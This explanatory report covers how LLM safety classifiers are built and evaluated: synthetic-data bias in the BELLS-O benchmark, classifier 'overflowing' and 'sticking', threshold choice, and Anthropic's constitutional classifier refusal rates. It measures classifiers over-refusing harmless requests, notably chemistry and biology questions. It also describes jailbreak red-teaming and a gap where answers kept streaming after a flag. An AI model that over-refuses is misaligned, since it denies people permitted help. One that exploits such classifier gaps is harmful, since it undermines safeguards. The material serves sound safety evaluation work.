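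0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 0.5%

or five times what the test suggested. These numbers are invented, but Mazza and Levi's classifiers, for example, scored 0.99 on synthetic tests and 0.85 on human-curated ones.

### A model that recognized its relative

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) found a related problem while comparing 33 systems for detecting harmful text and attacks in *BELLS-O*. In their first run, Ministral 3B, a small general-purpose model from Mistral, caught about 97% of the harmful prompts and won by a wide margin. The result looked suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts.

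They had a different model paraphrase those prompts, and Ministral's detection rate fell three points, to about 94%. Only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts had changed, so Ministral missed roughly 33 more of those 380, or 9%. No other system's score moved much, which suggests that Ministral had picked up on the style of a related model. Ministral hadn't been trained on these prompts, whereas a classifier trained on thousands of dialogues from one generator has far more opportunity to learn that generator's style.

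The model that selects the examples may also introduce a bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which synthetic prompts to keep and was one of the systems tested. It caught 77% of the synthetic prompts but only 58% of the others. This was the largest gap of any system, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second largest. Waibl and colleagues can't rule out that Haiku tended to keep prompts that are easy for Claude models to catch. But OpenAI's moderation system also did 10 points better on the synthetic prompts, so some of the gap may have another cause.

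A test set built from new attack techniques may still be familiar to the classifier. Sharma and colleagues built one from 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from their training data, but their answer classifier did better on it than on the ordinary test set. The new techniques changed the requests, which the answer classifier never reads. The attacks also seem to have made the model's answers worse, and therefore more suspicious.

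### How BELLS-O builds its test prompts

BELLS-O mixes prompts from three sources to limit its dependence on any one of them. Most of its 11 harm categories have 30 prompts written by the researchers, 40 from existing datasets and 30 synthetic ones. It also has 300 harmless prompts, none of them synthetic.

For the synthetic prompts, the uncensored model first sorts the handwritten examples into subtypes, writes five new examples and drafts instructions for the main task. It then follows those instructions to write prompts in batches of 15. From the second batch on, it receives a numbered list of the prompts it has already written and must not repeat an idea with only the target, place or tool changed. It must first write out which ideas it will avoid, and the program rejects any reply that doesn't do this.

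Four batches gave 60 prompts per category. A program removed exact duplicates, then Haiku grouped prompts with the same underlying idea and picked the 40 best and most varied. The researchers then chose 30 by hand. Two researchers approved every prompt in the final set, including those from other sources.

This process discards half of what the generator writes, compared with 13% in Martin and Roger's pipeline. This is practical for a test set because it is small. With a training set of 50,000 dialogues, the list of earlier prompts would soon become too long to include, and nobody could read every dialogue.

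For the paraphrasing step, the researchers collected about 7,000 human-written prompts, had the Mistral model rephrase each in three ways, and trained an older open model to turn the rephrased versions back into the originals. They then used this model to rewrite the synthetic prompts in a more human style. In a small check, four commercial detectors of AI-written text flagged the unparaphrased prompts but rated the paraphrased ones about the same as human writing.

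The test set for answers contains 1,300 synthetic answers and received less checking. One researcher read all 300 harmless answers and 200 of the 1,000 harmful ones.

### Errors, cost and speed

These are the results for seven of the 24 systems that Waibl and colleagues tested on requests. The costs are for processing one request at a time.

| System | Type | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Seconds per request | Cost per 1,000 |
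|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Safety classifier | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3B | General model | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Lakera Guard | Safety classifier | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Safety classifier | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
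| ShieldGemma 2B | Safety classifier | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |

The best safety classifiers match the best general models and are typically about five times as fast. Cost depends more on how a developer runs the system. Processing 512 requests together on a cheaper chip cut the cost of Qwen3Guard from 13 cents to less than half a cent per thousand requests.

Some misses reflect different policies. ShieldGemma caught none of the requests about hacking or privacy, topics its developers may not have meant it to cover. On average, the systems caught 91% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 66% in a category that includes plagiarism and academic cheating, which many services don't forbid.

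The general models' accuracy also depends on the prompt. All of them got the same short prompt, only a question about whether the text was harmful. In a separate trial, a longer prompt raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%.

The ranking changed when requests were disguised. General models mostly caught more of the jailbreaks, and their median false positive rate on harmless requests in the same disguises was 14%, compared with 50% for specialized detectors. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the specialized detectors react more to the form of an attack than to what the person wants. Classifiers can also learn this kind of shortcut from synthetic training data.

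#### What clear cases leave out

BELLS-O includes only clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts, so it can't measure how a system handles borderline ones. Qwen3Guard's 94.9% detection rate is for its strict setting, which counts its "controversial" label as harmful. The looser setting catches 82.3%. The strict setting blocks none of the 300 harmless prompts, so it appears to have no drawback, but any drawback would affect people with borderline requests, which the test leaves out. Waibl and colleagues expect such requests to raise false positives for every kind of system, but they didn't measure this.

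Three hundred harmless prompts are also too few to measure a low error rate. A system that blocks none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to 1.3%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would be 13,000 wrongly blocked requests. Ruling out a rate above 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless prompts with no errors.

### Overflowing and sticking

A test set built from the same policy as the training data also misses some failures, because it tests the classifier only on the question it was trained on. Martin and Roger found overflowing and sticking by changing either the subject of the dialogues or the question.

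The model trained on cybercrime overflowed, meaning it also flagged other harms. Its training data would have allowed this mistake. If every harmful dialogue in that data is about cybercrime, the rules "block cybercrime" and "block anything harmful" give the same labels, so training can't favor the narrower one. A test set of cybercrime dialogues would also give both rules the same score.

Whether overflowing is a problem depends on the product. A company that wants to block all serious harm might even welcome it. But if the developer runs a separate classifier for each policy, each with its own threshold and consequences, overflowing subjects people to the wrong policy's consequences. A cybersecurity classifier could block a novelist's question about poisons, and the developer would have trouble working out why.

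In sticking, the model kept flagging cybercrime when asked whether the user was French, a question it had answered correctly before training. Every training prompt contained the same question about cybercrime, so the model could get the right answers while ignoring it. This is a serious fault for a developer who plans to update a classifier by editing the policy in its prompt, because the model may keep applying the old policy.

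Several ordinary checks wouldn't have revealed either fault. Rewording the classification prompt didn't change performance, and neither did asking for "yes" or "no" instead of "1" or "0", but a model that ignored the question would also pass both checks. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on 42,000 cybercrime dialogues scored 0.856 on a standard instruction-following test, about the same as its 0.854 before training.

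Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both faults and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. The order of training matters. Each classification example trains the model on a single token, while an ordinary answer in Martin and Roger's instruction data averages about 4,000. In one experiment, they had 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 instruction examples, so the classification tokens made up

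3,000 / 800,003,000 ≈ 0.0004%

of the total. When they shuffled the two together, much of the benefit of the classification training disappeared. It survived when they did all the classification training first, although it lasted better in their largest model than in the smallest. Giving the classification examples 125 times the weight also helped.

The training also helped models monitor AI agents. A model trained only on cybercrime dialogues improved 75% as much as one trained directly on agents' actions.

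Martin and Roger didn't test their classifiers on conversations with real users. For that, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's own systems.

### Setting thresholds on real conversations

A classifier trained on synthetic data may give real conversations higher or lower scores than the dialogues it learned from, so a threshold chosen on synthetic data can be badly wrong in use. Sharma and colleagues instead chose their threshold with the help of WildChat, a public collection of a million logged ChatGPT conversations, and OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

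Their system has one threshold for requests and another for answers. They tried many combinations and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits:

- At most 0.5 percentage points more false positives on longer WildChat conversations than without the classifiers.
- A false positive rate of at most 5% on WildChat conversations with a single message from the user.
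- At most 5 percentage points more false positives on OR-Bench than without the classifiers.

In a simplified version with invented numbers and only the first limit, the choice might look like this:

| Request threshold | Answer threshold | Extra false positives | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 points | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 points | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 points | 97% |

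The developer would pick the middle row, because the last one breaks the limit. If better training data let the classifier catch 96% of jailbreaks at the same false positive rate, the developer would still accept 0.4 points, and the improvement would appear only in the last column. The refusal rate on similar traffic therefore depends largely on how many mistakes the developer decides to accept, and it is little evidence about the training data unless the share of attacks caught is reported with it.

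### From 44% to 0.05%

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several generations of its classifiers. The first three rows come from Sharma and colleagues' 2025 paper, and the others come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026).

| System | Subject of the policy | Effect on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Weapons of mass destruction | About 44% refused |
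| Improved method with the prototype's policy | Weapons of mass destruction | About 1.74% false positives |
| Improved method with a new policy | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Later system with separate request and answer classifiers | Weapons of mass destruction | 0.073% refused |
| Exchange classifier | Weapons of mass destruction | 0.038% refused |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | Weapons of mass destruction | 0.036% refused |
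| Final system with a probe | Weapons of mass destruction | 0.050% flagged |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The 0.38 points are the increase in refusals over the unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.55 points. The 0.05% is the share of requests that the system flagged during a month of shadow deployment, in which it scored live traffic without affecting it. Nobody reports how many of the flagged requests were forbidden, so at most 0.05% of requests were flagged by mistake.

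#### The prototype

Anthropic designed the prototype and set its thresholds to resist attack. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

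One report looked like a complete success at first, but the system had kept showing up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier flagged it. A test set of dialogues could not have revealed this, because the classifier had given the right score.

#### The improved version

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the harmless half of the policy, added more ways of transforming the training examples and reset the thresholds. They based the classifiers on a smaller model to save computing power. With the prototype's policy, the improved method cut false positives on real traffic to about 1.74%. With a narrower policy on chemical weapons, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the guarded model refused more than 95% of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers.

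Two of these changes concern the data, and the team's separate experiments suggest that both help. But the prototype's thresholds were unusually strict, so the new thresholds alone might explain much of the fall from 44%. Retesting the prototype with the new thresholds, or the new classifier with the old ones, would have separated the effects. The drop from 1.74% to 0.38 points coincides with a change of policy, and a classifier that covers fewer subjects will normally block less.

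#### The January 2026 system

The final system starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activations. The main model computes these anyway while it writes its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate exchange classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

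The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check. Out of a million requests, that would be 55,000, of which 500 would be flagged at the end. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so using both is more reliable than using either alone.

Most of the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 may come from the choice of thresholds rather than from this design. The older design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers, had already reached 0.073% in the 2026 comparison, on a policy that covered more kinds of weapon. The team had set that system's thresholds so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, whereas the earlier limit for longer conversations was an increase of 0.5 points. The two limits aren't defined in quite the same way, but the limit and the older design's refusal rate both fell by a factor of about five.

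The final system flags slightly more traffic than the two versions before it, but it uses only 3.5% as much computing power as the older design. Attackers found 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in the final system, compared with 0.019 in the older one. This difference is uncertain because it is based on one weakness in the final system and 13 in the older one.

As far as the paper shows, little of this progress came from the training data. The team generated the data by the same method as before, and training the probe on more than a quarter of it did not improve performance. But they suggest that future classifiers could improve with data closer to real traffic, or with synthetic examples designed to teach the intended boundary.

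### Who gets refused

A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for a small group of users. Sharma and colleagues found that their 2025 classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, including harmless ones from real users in WildChat. The classifiers also flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions in a standard test. If such questions made up 0.5% of traffic, wrongly refusing 26% of them would add only 0.13 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, even though chemists would find the product close to unusable.

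The newer design may not solve this. In the 2026 experiments, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers, although all had the same refusal rate on WildChat. The published rate for the final system covers all traffic, with no separate figure for scientists.

Two figures from 2026 suggest the problem but don't measure it. Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, but that figure doesn't show how many harmless requests its classifiers blocked before. The 12.2% refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues found for student defenders came from chat models rather than separate classifiers.

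Measuring the false positive rate among biologists, for example, would require a sample chosen for that purpose. If 1% of conversations are about biology, a random sample of 5,000 contains about 50 of them, and a single mistake changes the measured rate by two percentage points. A developer could instead collect 3,000 harmless biology conversations and have specialists confirm the labels. If the true rate is 1%, the classifier would block about 30 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 0.4 percentage points and to see which questions it wrongly blocks.
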